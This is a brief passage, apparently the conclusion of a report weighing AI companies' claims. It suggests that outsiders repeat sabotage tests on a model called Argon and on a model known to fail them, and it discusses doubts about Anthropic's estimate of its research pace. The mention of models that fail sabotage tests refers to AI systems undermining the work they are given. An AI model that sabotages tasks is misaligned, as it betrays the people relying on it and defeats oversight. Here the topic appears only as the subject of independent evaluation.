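The verdict on Google's claim could still improve if outsiders repeated the sabotage tests on Argon and on a model known to fail them. More evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research could show that its number was right, but readers in August still would not have seen the company's own doubts.
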